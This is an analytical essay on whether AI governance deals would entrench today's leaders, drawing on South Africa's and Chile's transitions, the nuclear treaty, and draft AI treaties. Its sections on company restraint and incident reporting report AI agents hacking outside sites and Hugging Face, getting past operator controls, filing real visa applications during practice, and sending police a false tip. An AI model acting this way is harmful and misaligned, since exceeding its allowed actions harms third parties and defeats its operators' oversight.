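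Mamdani accuses the truth commission of overlooking apartheid's beneficiaries. The commission named just over 20,000 individual victims of killing, torture, abduction and severe ill-treatment, but it did not count the millions whom the state had forced to move or had arrested under the pass laws, which controlled where black people could travel and work. White South Africans who had never hurt anyone could watch the hearings and conclude that apartheid was the work of a few brutal policemen, although it had given them better schools, jobs and land. This criticism seems at first to contradict Mamdani's case for the settlement, because if beneficiaries are fellow survivors, it is not obvious why they should owe anyone compensation.

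He reconciles the two positions by separating punishment from reform and by asking what each institution could do. Without a revolution, the negotiators could not have won social justice along with the vote. The commission, which did not have to bargain with anyone, could have explained to its daily television audience who had gained from apartheid and why further reform was necessary.

He does not excuse the negotiators completely. In the first local elections after apartheid, at least 30 percent of a council's seats had to come from areas that were not historically black, and a council needed a two-thirds majority to pass its budget. Another 40 percent of the seats were filled proportionally, and councillors from those areas needed only about one in twelve of these to block any budget. These rules protected the places where white wealth was concentrated, at the level of government that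 supplied water, roads and electricity.

The commission has a fair defence. Its governing law required it to investigate gross violations of human rights, and extending "severe ill-treatment" to cover millions of forced removals would have overwhelmed a temporary body. It also held hearings on the role of business and recommended a wealth tax, so it did not ignore the beneficiaries altogether. Mamdani is more convincing about what most viewers took from the hearings, which spent far more time on individual killings than on the ordinary working of apartheid.

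His distinction between perpetrators and beneficiaries is useful whatever one thinks of the commission. A white child who started school in Johannesburg in 1980 had done nothing wrong, but the state spent several times as much on her education as on a black child's. Nobody could justly put her on trial for that, but the state could ask her to pay more tax as an adult without accusing her of anything or breaking a promise about amnesty. In practice, it would be hard to separate what she gained from apartheid from what she gained through her own work, since both are now part of the same salary, house and pension.

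## AI governance deals that would leave present leaders in place

An agreement on AI also has to start from the positions that countries and companies already hold. Nearly all the companies that train the most capable AI models are American or Chinese, and most specialised AI chips are in the two countries' data centres. Several proposals for limiting dangerous AI would let these countries and companies keep much of what they have while making it harder for others to catch up. The proposals differ in who could keep what, and for how long.

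### The nuclear model

Drafters borrow most often from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that test, China by little more than two years. India did not explode a device until 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined.

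Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised weapon states may keep their weapons but promise not to pass them on. All the other parties promise not to make or acquire any, and only they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they comply. In return, article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges countries with the technology to help them. Article V promised them low-cost access to peaceful nuclear explosions, for jobs such as digging canals, but this was never provided. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, with no deadline. Inspectors can catch a country that diverts uranium to a bomb, but a weapon state can keep its arsenal for decades and still claim to be willing to negotiate. Each of the five can also veto any amendment, as can any country that sits on the IAEA's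 board at the time.

States without nuclear weapons had one real source of leverage, Article X, which required a conference after 25 years to decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or only for fixed periods. Kimball and Rydell (2020) recount in *The NPT in 1995* that many developing countries feared an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals for good without having to answer for them. South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs before joining the treaty in 1991, worked with Indonesia on a package to extend the treaty indefinitely, strengthen the five-yearly review conferences, and adopt a disarmament programme that included completing a nuclear test ban by 1996. Arab states also obtained a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

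The parties adopted the package in May 1995 without a vote. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Canada had already signed up more than half of them for an indefinite extension, and the conference president got all the parties to agree that this majority existed. Many people have since argued that the extension was conditional on the other promises, though those promises appear only in the preamble to the extension decision.

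Countries signed the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The United States and Russia scrapped most of their Cold War warheads, but the last treaty limiting their arsenals has expired. The 2026 NPT review conference ended without agreement, as the previous two had, mainly because of a dispute between the United States and Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five weapon states, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft text.

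The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine. But in 1995 the states without nuclear weapons gave up their power to let it expire, and since then they have had little to bargain with except the threat to leave.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, because it thinks the race could end in human extinction.

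The draft limits training, the computation that gives a model its abilities. It measures the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it beforehand |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
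| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the deal would let people keep running all of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its developer could keep it and train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP, a thirtieth of the original amount, but a newcomer building a rival could use at most 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what DeepSeek had used.

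One reason Scher and colleagues give for exempting old models is that developers have released many of them for anyone to download, so nobody could stop people from running them. That reason does not apply to models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep on their own servers. The case for exempting those is that people find them useful and that running them seemed safe.

The judgement about safety is already out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer by doing AI research. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty signed today would grandfather far more capable systems. Scher and colleagues had warned that once models could bring superintelligence much closer in this way, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how developers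 train new ones.

Owners would keep their chips too. Within 120 days, each government would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into someone else's building and use it remotely. Member countries could normally buy more chips, but they would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy chipmaking machines. Either power could therefore stop another country from building its own chip factories, and countries that already have them would keep their advantage.

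The two powers would also govern the agreement, starting as the only members of its Executive Council. The Council acts by consensus, so each could block any decision. Other countries could recommend amendments, but only the Council could adopt them, whereas an amendment to the nuclear treaty also needs a majority of all the parties. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, and Brazil would have no vote on whether to keep that rule.

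In other ways the draft is harder on the leaders than the nuclear treaty. The United States and China would have to accept inspections of their own data centres. Military and intelligence sites might get lighter treatment, and Scher and colleagues admit this could look unfair. The United States would give up its technological lead, and both countries' companies would have to stop training larger models, whereas the nuclear powers could go on designing new warheads.

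The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits, such as a record over several years of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend). The Council would decide when the world had met them. A country could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the others could sabotage or bomb its facilities. These rules would formally apply to every member, but they would be much easier to enforce against Brazil than against China.

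### Chips for countries that qualify

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) replaces the fixed cut-off with a test that any country could in principle pass. A new International AI Agency would set safety standards for the largest training runs. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries that produce the most advanced AI chips would sell them in large quantities only to countries that met those standards. A country that fell short could improve its rules and try again.

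The producers would hold a great deal of power, since the companies that control the key steps are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. New generations of chips arrive so often that a country could not rely on its existing stock for long. The restriction would hardly affect ordinary electronics, however, since Belfield estimates that it would cover roughly one in 400,000 chips.

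Belfield expects critics to say this unfairly divides countries that are allowed a dangerous capability from those that are not, and he names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that could resent it. He also thinks the agency would probably begin without China. He answers the charge that his plan is hostile to China by saying that American export controls already cut the country off from advanced chips, and that the agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. This is a fair point if the baseline is the export controls of 2024, but if it is the open market before the controls began in October 2022, China would be asking for access it used to have.

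### When the limits would end

Neither proposal has an end date for its restrictions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most only set out how a dissatisfied country could leave.

Finke recommends capping training for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions under which developers could safely exceed the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far,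 which took about four months, so signatories would have time to leave and stay ahead if a country outside the agreement started building one.

Unlike the sunset clause on South Africa's cabinet seats, this clause would end the restrictions while leaving the leading developers with their advantages in chips, staff and models. Finke notes that developers who expected the cap to end could use the time to prepare for a burst of new work, and those with the most money could prepare best. A country that had kept to the cap for five years might then be further behind than when it signed.

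The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the agreements in Finke's survey, set unequal limits for a fixed minimum term. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. All three had to scrap ships, so Britain and the United States made real sacrifices too, but Japanese nationalists resented their country's lower limit. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, when the minimum term ended.

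### Shares and existing property

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, and that people, funds and governments anywhere in the world be able to buy shares in them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at practically any intellectual task. Bostrom compares his model with a secret national project and an international laboratory. It needs fewer new institutions than either, because company law and property rights already exist and investors broadly trust them. Foreigners who owned part of the leading company would also have less reason to fear its success.

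Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its shares later rise tenfold. A founder with 5 percent goes from $50 billion to $500 billion, while a small country that bought 0.1 percent for $1 billion ends up with $10 billion. The gap between them has also grown tenfold, and people who could not afford shares get none of this return. If buyers already expect the rise, the price they pay the founder will include much of it. Governments could spread the gains through taxes or buy shares on behalf of their citizens. But the plan itself starts from today's distribution of wealth, leaves present shareholders their full stake, and sets no date for revisiting that arrangement.

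### Grandfathering in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already grandfathers existing products. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Under article 111, models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that released a model in July 2025 therefore got two years to meet rules that applied immediately to a competitor's September release. This advantage is limited because developers replace their leading models every few months, and each new model must follow the rules from the start.

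The same article is more lenient toward high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A system that is on the market before the high-risk rules take effect is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The cut-off was to be 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone both the rules and the cut-off to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies thus gained up to two more years to launch products that may never have to comply with the rules.

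| Arrangement | What present holders keep | Who benefits | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaty | Nuclear weapons | Five states that had tested by 1967 | No end date since 1995 |
| Scher and colleagues | Existing models and chips; seats on the Council | Their owners; the United States and China | No end date |
| Belfield | Control over sales of advanced chips | Chip-producing states | No end date |
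| Finke | Existing lead in chips and skills | Leading signatories | Cap ends after 5 to 7 years unless the parties agree on conditions; the lead may last longer |
| Bostrom | Shares and future profits | Present shareholders and anyone who can buy in | No end date |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Time to comply | Developers of models on sale before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Exemption | Companies whose systems are on sale before the rules apply | A significant design change |

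### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Governments have agreed on much less than any of these drafts would require. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

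A week later Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six large American technology companies. Talks with China continued nonetheless. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had declared the dialogue launched.

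A hotline may help one government warn another about an accident, but it doesn't settle who may build advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China has promised to stop training larger models, admit foreign inspectors or give other countries a say.

### Objections from those left out

India has made the best-known case against dividing states into two classes. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister in 1998, published the essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid* after India's nuclear tests that year. He objected that five countries treated nuclear weapons as essential to their own security but forbidden to everyone else. Poorer countries have a similar complaint about AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, examined seven leading international initiatives on AI governance and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none.

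Smaller developers fear that safety rules will protect their largest competitors. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, critics accused him of trying to keep newer companies from catching up. That autumn, signatories to a statement organised by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition.

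The usual answer is that a high threshold leaves small companies alone. This answer works well for the approach Belfield describes, which reserves extra scrutiny for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. He argues that such runs will soon cost billions of dollars, more than any start-up could raise. The answer works less well for the draft treaty, whose ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of that level. A small start-up could operate under the treaty without much trouble, but it could never grow to rival the companies whose old models remain on sale.

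Supporters of a treaty reply to the excluded states that no limit can work without the leading countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did not restrain anyone else, another country would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. They conclude that an agreement must accommodate the two powers' strategic interests. They add that preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone would benefit every country, including those that had no vote.

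This is a strong argument for including the United States and China and offering them enough to sign, but it does not show that they need everything the draft gives them. Both might accept a veto that expired after ten years, for example, or a larger council.

The argument also applies to more countries than the draft's two founding members. A single Dutch company makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. If seats go to countries whose cooperation an agreement needs, the Netherlands has a good claim to one, and so would Taiwan if its disputed status allowed it to join. Kenya has no such claim because an agreement could work without it, but Kenyans would also have to live with the result.

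## How far the transitions serve as precedents for AI deals

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between AI agreements and the transitions in Spain, Chile or South Africa, so no specialist has yet tested the one below. It covers the threat each side can make, the direction power is moving, the consent of outsiders, the expiry of privileges, and immunity in return for disclosure.

### What an analogy can show

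Writers on AI governance have drawn mostly on nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics object that a bomb is one kind of weapon, made from materials that inspectors can find, while AI is software with uses across the economy, developed mostly by private companies. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison still helps in three ways. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a rivalry precisely. It helps people identify approaches that are likely to fail. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments in the 1940s seriously considered putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body.

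None of this requires the two cases to match closely, but a close match would be needed to predict that an AI treaty would succeed because a nuclear one did. Some works in the review also warn that history cannot be rerun and that the nuclear age is only one case. Hatz adds that AI is changing so quickly that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

The three transitions have similar limits. They are a small sample of successes, and they took place inside countries that already had courts, police and a parliament, which the world as a whole lacks. But unlike the nuclear treaty, they can provide evidence of how privileges end, because most of the political privileges that the old regimes kept have ended, while the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons.

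The British think tank Chatham House (2026) used a wider range of cases to argue that lasting rules usually follow a disaster. For instance, governments agreed on nuclear safety norms after the 1986 Chernobyl accident and on new rules for banks after the 2007–08 financial crisis. These examples cannot show how often a disaster leads to no rules. If the pattern holds for AI, however, negotiators will probably draft an agreement in a hurry, and the existing distribution of chips and models will be the easiest place to start.

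### A threat to keep racing

The old regimes could use soldiers and police against their opponents. An AI company has neither, and its main threat is to stay out of an agreement and keep training larger models. The United States and China have armies, but their most obvious threat in talks about AI is also to keep developing it.

The argument that leaders will not sign without concessions supports concessions to the US and Chinese governments much better than concessions to the developers they regulate. Aylwin could not simply order Chile's army to accept trials, because the army could respond with force. A government with working courts can order a company to stop training a model. The company can lobby, sue or move staff abroad, which may delay a law for years, but it cannot overthrow the government.

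A threat to race is also easier to carry out than a coup. Officers who rebel must act, and may go to prison if they fail, while a developer that refuses a deal only has to keep doing what it already does. But a company that thinks the race is dangerous may want to stop if its rivals also stop. The Center for American Progress reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside sites. Both companies paused training, largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards, and expressed support for a coordinated slowdown.

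A company that holds this view needs proof that its competitors will stop, and may not need much reward for stopping. Pinochet's officers, by contrast, wanted protection for themselves. But a public statement is easy to make, and the restarts suggest what each company will do without an agreement. Negotiators could learn more by offering strong inspections with few privileges and seeing which companies refuse.

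### Leaders who may grow stronger

In the earlier bargaining example, a regime's chance of winning a fight fell from 0.75 to 0.1 after it gave up control of its soldiers, and its opponents could then demand new terms. AI leaders may instead grow stronger after a deal, because they keep their chips, staff and models, and those models can help with further research.

The same formula applies if "fighting" means racing without an agreement. Cooperation is still worth 100 to the two sides together, and a race destroys 40. Suppose the leader's chance of winning the race rises from 0.75 to 0.95 after the deal. Its expected value from racing rises from 45 to 57 (0.95 × 60), and the outsider's falls from 15 to 3. The surplus from cooperating is still 40, so a new bargain would give the leader 77 and the outsider 23.

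| Situation | Leader's chance of winning | Expected from racing (leader/other side) | Agreed split (leader/other side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing, with a weak outsider | 0.75 | 45/15 | 65/35 |
| After the leader grows | 0.95 | 57/3 | 77/23 |
| The same, if a race destroys only 20 | 0.95 | 76/4 | 86/14 |
| At signing, with an equal rival | 0.5 | 30/30 | 50/50 |

The leader would now gain 12 by reopening the deal, but it may not be able to force a renegotiation. It gets 65 under the old terms and expects only 57 from racing, so an outsider could reasonably treat a threat to leave as a bluff. The threat becomes believable if the leader thinks a race would destroy less than about 32. A government that takes the dangers of AI lightly can therefore demand better terms more credibly than one that takes them seriously.

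If the whole agreement expires, the outsider loses its protection. The alternative to a new deal is then a race, and the two sides bargain again with 57 and 3 as their fallback payoffs. South Africa's sunset clause helped the ANC because the ANC was becoming stronger, so an expiry date in an AI deal would help the leader if the leader is the one gaining strength.

A weak outsider might sign anyway, since even the worse split gives it 23, more than the 15 it could get from racing today. An equal rival, which expects 30 from racing now, would have reason to refuse. If it foresees that the leader will pull ahead and cut its share to 23, it is better off racing at once or sabotaging the leader's data centres. This is the old regime's commitment problem with the roles reversed.

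The Baruch Plan of 1946 may have failed for a similar reason. The United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control, but would have given up its own bombs only after the controls were working. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The study also argues that the later non-proliferation treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Cold War hostility and disputes over sovereignty also damaged the plan, so its failure is only suggestive evidence.

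AI leaders may not pull away. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Washington cannot stop China from acquiring more computing power indefinitely, and that each increase in computing power brings a smaller gain in performance. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. If the laggards catch up, the original example applies and the leader needs the guarantees. Even then, the United States and China could both move further ahead of a country such as Brazil.

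A cap on training might slow the leaders, but Finke expects progress to continue because developers would still improve their data and algorithms. An outsider that fears the outcome in the second row of the table should therefore ask for its share early, in forms that are hard to take back, such as chips delivered in the first year or a vote that nobody can remove without its consent.

### Who speaks for people outside the talks

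Desmond Tutu could defend South Africa's negotiators by pointing out that many of them had suffered under apartheid and that voters then elected them. People who negotiate about AI have a much weaker claim to represent everyone who bears the risk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* includes a photograph of a White House lunch that week, and the guests named in it all ran technology companies or held office in Washington.

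People excluded from an AI deal would also have a different complaint from those excluded from the transitions. Elvira Gómez had a claim against particular policemen for a killing in 1973, whereas the main objection to leaving the leading AI companies in place concerns what they may do next. The companies got their positions mainly through research and investment, although authors and publishers dispute how they obtained their training data. The existing distribution of power is therefore less tainted than Pinochet's Senate seats, but consent is harder to obtain because a dangerous system could harm people in every country.

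One answer is that each state can decide whether to join, but that choice means little if a country that refuses can no longer buy chips. Another is to use the United Nations. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* notes that the General Assembly has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Smaller countries can speak there, but neither body can change a bargain between the two largest powers.

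Some proposals instead offer outsiders a share of the benefits. Hatz describes "NPT+", under which a limited number of states would hold advanced AI, follow agreed rules for its use and share the gains with others. Such payments can compensate people for a decision they had no part in, as Gómez's pension did, but they are not consent. Letting outsiders vote on whether to renew the deal would come closer to consent. States without nuclear weapons had only one such vote, in 1995. Repeated votes at fixed intervals would have let them keep some of their leverage.

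Outsiders also have reason to insist on joining at the start. CircleID's *SAFE for whom*, a commentary on a scheme for reporting AI incidents, warns that by the end of a pilot phase the founding members will have settled the categories and working habits. Chile's experience supports the warning. The Concertación opposed the two-seat electoral system from outside, then won seats under it and took until 2015 to replace it.

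### Ending a privilege with its holders' help

The sunset clause on the National Party's cabinet seats was easy to enforce because the ANC, which gained from the expiry, also controlled parliament. The National Party could not have kept the seats after 1999 without the ANC's agreement. In an AI agreement led by the United States and China, the two countries would have to help end their own privileges, because they would control most of the chips, supply many of the inspectors and have the votes to block changes.

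An end date is more credible if others hold something that the leader will still need afterwards. Finke mentions proposals under which each signatory would hold digital keys to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt it by withholding them. Without such a system, he thinks a country's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation. Chipmaking equipment could serve a similar purpose, since its makers are spread across several countries, but only if they were willing to stop selling to the United States or China.

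Whether a special vote on the council ends by default matters as much as the date set for ending it. The vote should lapse unless the other members renew it, so that its holder has to persuade them. If it continues until everyone agrees to abolish it, the holder can keep it by refusing, as Chile's right did for years with the appointed senators. The clause should also end only the privilege and leave the safety limits in force, or the leaders could regain their freedom to race by waiting for the limits to expire.

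Arms control treaties show that an end date does little by itself. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons from 2011, had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years. The two governments extended it only days before it was due to lapse in February 2021, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles, had no end date, but the United States withdrew under its exit clause in 2002. A powerful state can abandon either kind of agreement if it thinks it will do better alone.

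Finke also warns that companies and other interested groups can concentrate their lobbying around a renewal date. Replacing the date with a condition creates different problems. If the limits ended after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep them could cause an incident. If they ended once a particular country joined a global AI project, that country could prolong them by staying out.

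A less obvious difficulty is that the limits themselves may need frequent revision. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals with training compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Many call for regular review because better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less computation. One calls for a meeting at least once a year, and another group of researchers suggests revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

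Suppose the ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a grandfathered model used 10²⁶, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. If the threshold never changes, a newcomer can match the old model after a little over four years. If officials lower the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep the danger constant, the newcomer never catches up, and good safety practice makes a temporary lead permanent. To avoid this, the agreement could set a date on which owners must retire the old models, or open them to others if the models have proved safe.

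### Immunity in return for reporting

South Africa's amnesty committee gave immunity to people who disclosed everything relevant about a political crime. Governments want similar information from AI developers, whose staff may be the only people who know that a model has misbehaved. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes one such case. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

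The US government has since tried to define what companies should report. In October, voluntary federal guidance introduced the term "control incident" for cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets past its operator's controls (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The guidance also covers near misses. For example, Anthropic reported that one of its own models, which was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real website.

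Hoefer points out that a candid report is also useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor, because it records what the company knew and when. The White House first relied on threats. Its new task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent, reports that the White House changed its approach in November, when officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that volunteer information about critical incidents. Even if every agency agreed, that would not stop private lawsuits.

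| Arrangement | What must be disclosed | Protection offered | Who learns the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's amnesty | All relevant facts about a political crime | No prosecution or civil suit | Victims' families and the public |
| US aviation safety reports | Hazards and mistakes | Limited immunity from penalties | Investigators, who remove names |
| SAFE, an industry proposal | AI security incidents and near misses | Confidentiality, but no legal immunity | Members and affected organisations; later, the public in part |
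| White House recommendation | Critical AI incidents | Limits on regulatory liability for 12 months | Federal officials |

More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, back the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive lists its proposed deadlines: 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* says the aim is shared learning, not blame, and that members' existing legal duties would still apply.

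TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* compares this unfavourably with aviation. American pilots and other staff have filed more than a million safety reports with NASA, which is not their regulator. NASA removes their names, and the regulator waives penalties for those who report. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, so it is far narrower than an amnesty for murder. The scheme probably works because reporters give up little and most of the conduct they report is minor. An AI company that reports a serious breach has much more to lose, and removing its name may not hide its identity because only a few companies train the most capable models.

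People who follow these proposals disagree about whether reporting would increase companies' legal risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warns that reporting could lead to lawsuits. The Future Society, an AI policy group, answers that a well-designed system would reduce the risk because companies could show that they had acted reasonably. Both may be right, since whether a report helps or hurts a company can depend on how careful the company was.

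Most of South Africa's generals stayed silent despite the protection on offer, which suggests that protection alone will not be enough to get AI companies to report incidents. A company might lose 100 million dollars if someone else exposed an incident, but 20 million in lawsuits and lost business if it reported the incident itself. Reporting then saves the company money only if the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. A safe harbour that halves the cost of reporting lowers this threshold to 10 percent. If outsiders have only a 2 percent chance of finding out, the company stays silent with or without the safe harbour.

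That chance may be low. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company did not notice until late September, and told the police in early October. Under the federal guidance, developers should preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard to tamper with. This would make it riskier for them to stay silent about an incident, but inspectors would still need the right to read the logs.

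The promise of protection must also last, because a lawyer who does not know whether the protection will exist next month will advise a client to say less. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned in September that the liability protections in a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information would lapse at the end of that month unless Congress acted. In November the law was again a month from expiry, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

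South Africa's amnesty covered a conflict that had ended, whereas an AI safe harbour covers companies that will keep training models. Unconditional protection could make them less careful. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation (2026) proposes making reporting compulsory and protecting companies that disclose promptly, unless they were grossly negligent or acted intentionally. A safe harbour should also let injured people sue for their losses, which South Africa's amnesty did not allow.

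A related proposal before the US House of Representatives (2026) would protect companies from antitrust law when they coordinate to delay or limit AI development for security reasons, provided they first give the Attorney General written notice. This protection could make a pause easier to arrange, but it could also help the largest companies agree on a pace that suits them, so outsiders should be able to see the notice and challenge it.

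### Speed against entrenchment

The best argument for grandfathering is that it may get the leaders to stop sooner. Suppose an unrestrained race carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and letting the leaders keep their models and chips shortens the negotiations from four years to two. The risk during the talks then falls from about 7.8 percent to about 4 percent. If the catastrophe is human extinction, almost any unfairness in the terms looks small compared with that difference. The argument depends on the danger being real and on the concession saving time, neither of which the transitions can establish.

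Refusing to grandfather may not prevent entrenchment either. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four possible futures. They rate the risk of locking in a harmful political order as high if the United States races to control advanced AI alone, and as medium under an internationally coordinated halt. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher work for an institute that favours a halt. But they are right to compare an unfair treaty with what would happen without one, as Slovo did when he defended the sunset clause.

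The best argument against grandfathering is that developers will expect it and race faster to build models before a treaty. For example, a developer might be deciding whether to spend 2 billion dollars on a model that would earn 1.5 billion in an open market. If it sees a 25 percent chance of a treaty that would exempt the model and ban new rivals, raising the model's earnings to 5 billion, the expected earnings are 0.75 × 1.5 plus 0.25 × 5, or about 2.4 billion. The developer therefore builds a model it would not otherwise have built.

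Exemptions can also outlive their purpose, as Chile's appointed Senate seats did. If an AI leader grew richer and more capable while others obeyed the limits, it would be harder to dislodge than ageing generals were. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, draws a similar warning from nuclear weapons, biotechnology and lie detectors, arguing that self-policing by experts is never enough without democratic oversight.

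Backdating the cut-off would partly answer the objection about racing. The nuclear treaty's cut-off of January 1967 fell eighteen months before it opened for signature, so nobody could qualify by rushing to test a weapon after reading the terms. South Africa, by contrast, moved its amnesty cut-off later to cover the far-right bombers of 1994. Even with a backdated cut-off, developers who guess years ahead that a treaty is coming would still have an incentive to race, and leading developers with newer models will resist it.

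### Terms the record favours

The case for speed justifies letting leaders keep some of what they have for a limited time, but it justifies a permanent exemption only if they would refuse anything less. Negotiators should test whether they would refuse before conceding a permanent exemption.

| Term | Main support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges that lapse unless others renew them | Pinochet's command ended on its fixed date; Chile's appointed seats, which needed the right's consent to abolish, lasted until 2006 | Fairly high that vetoes last longer; moderate that a date would bind a growing AI leader |
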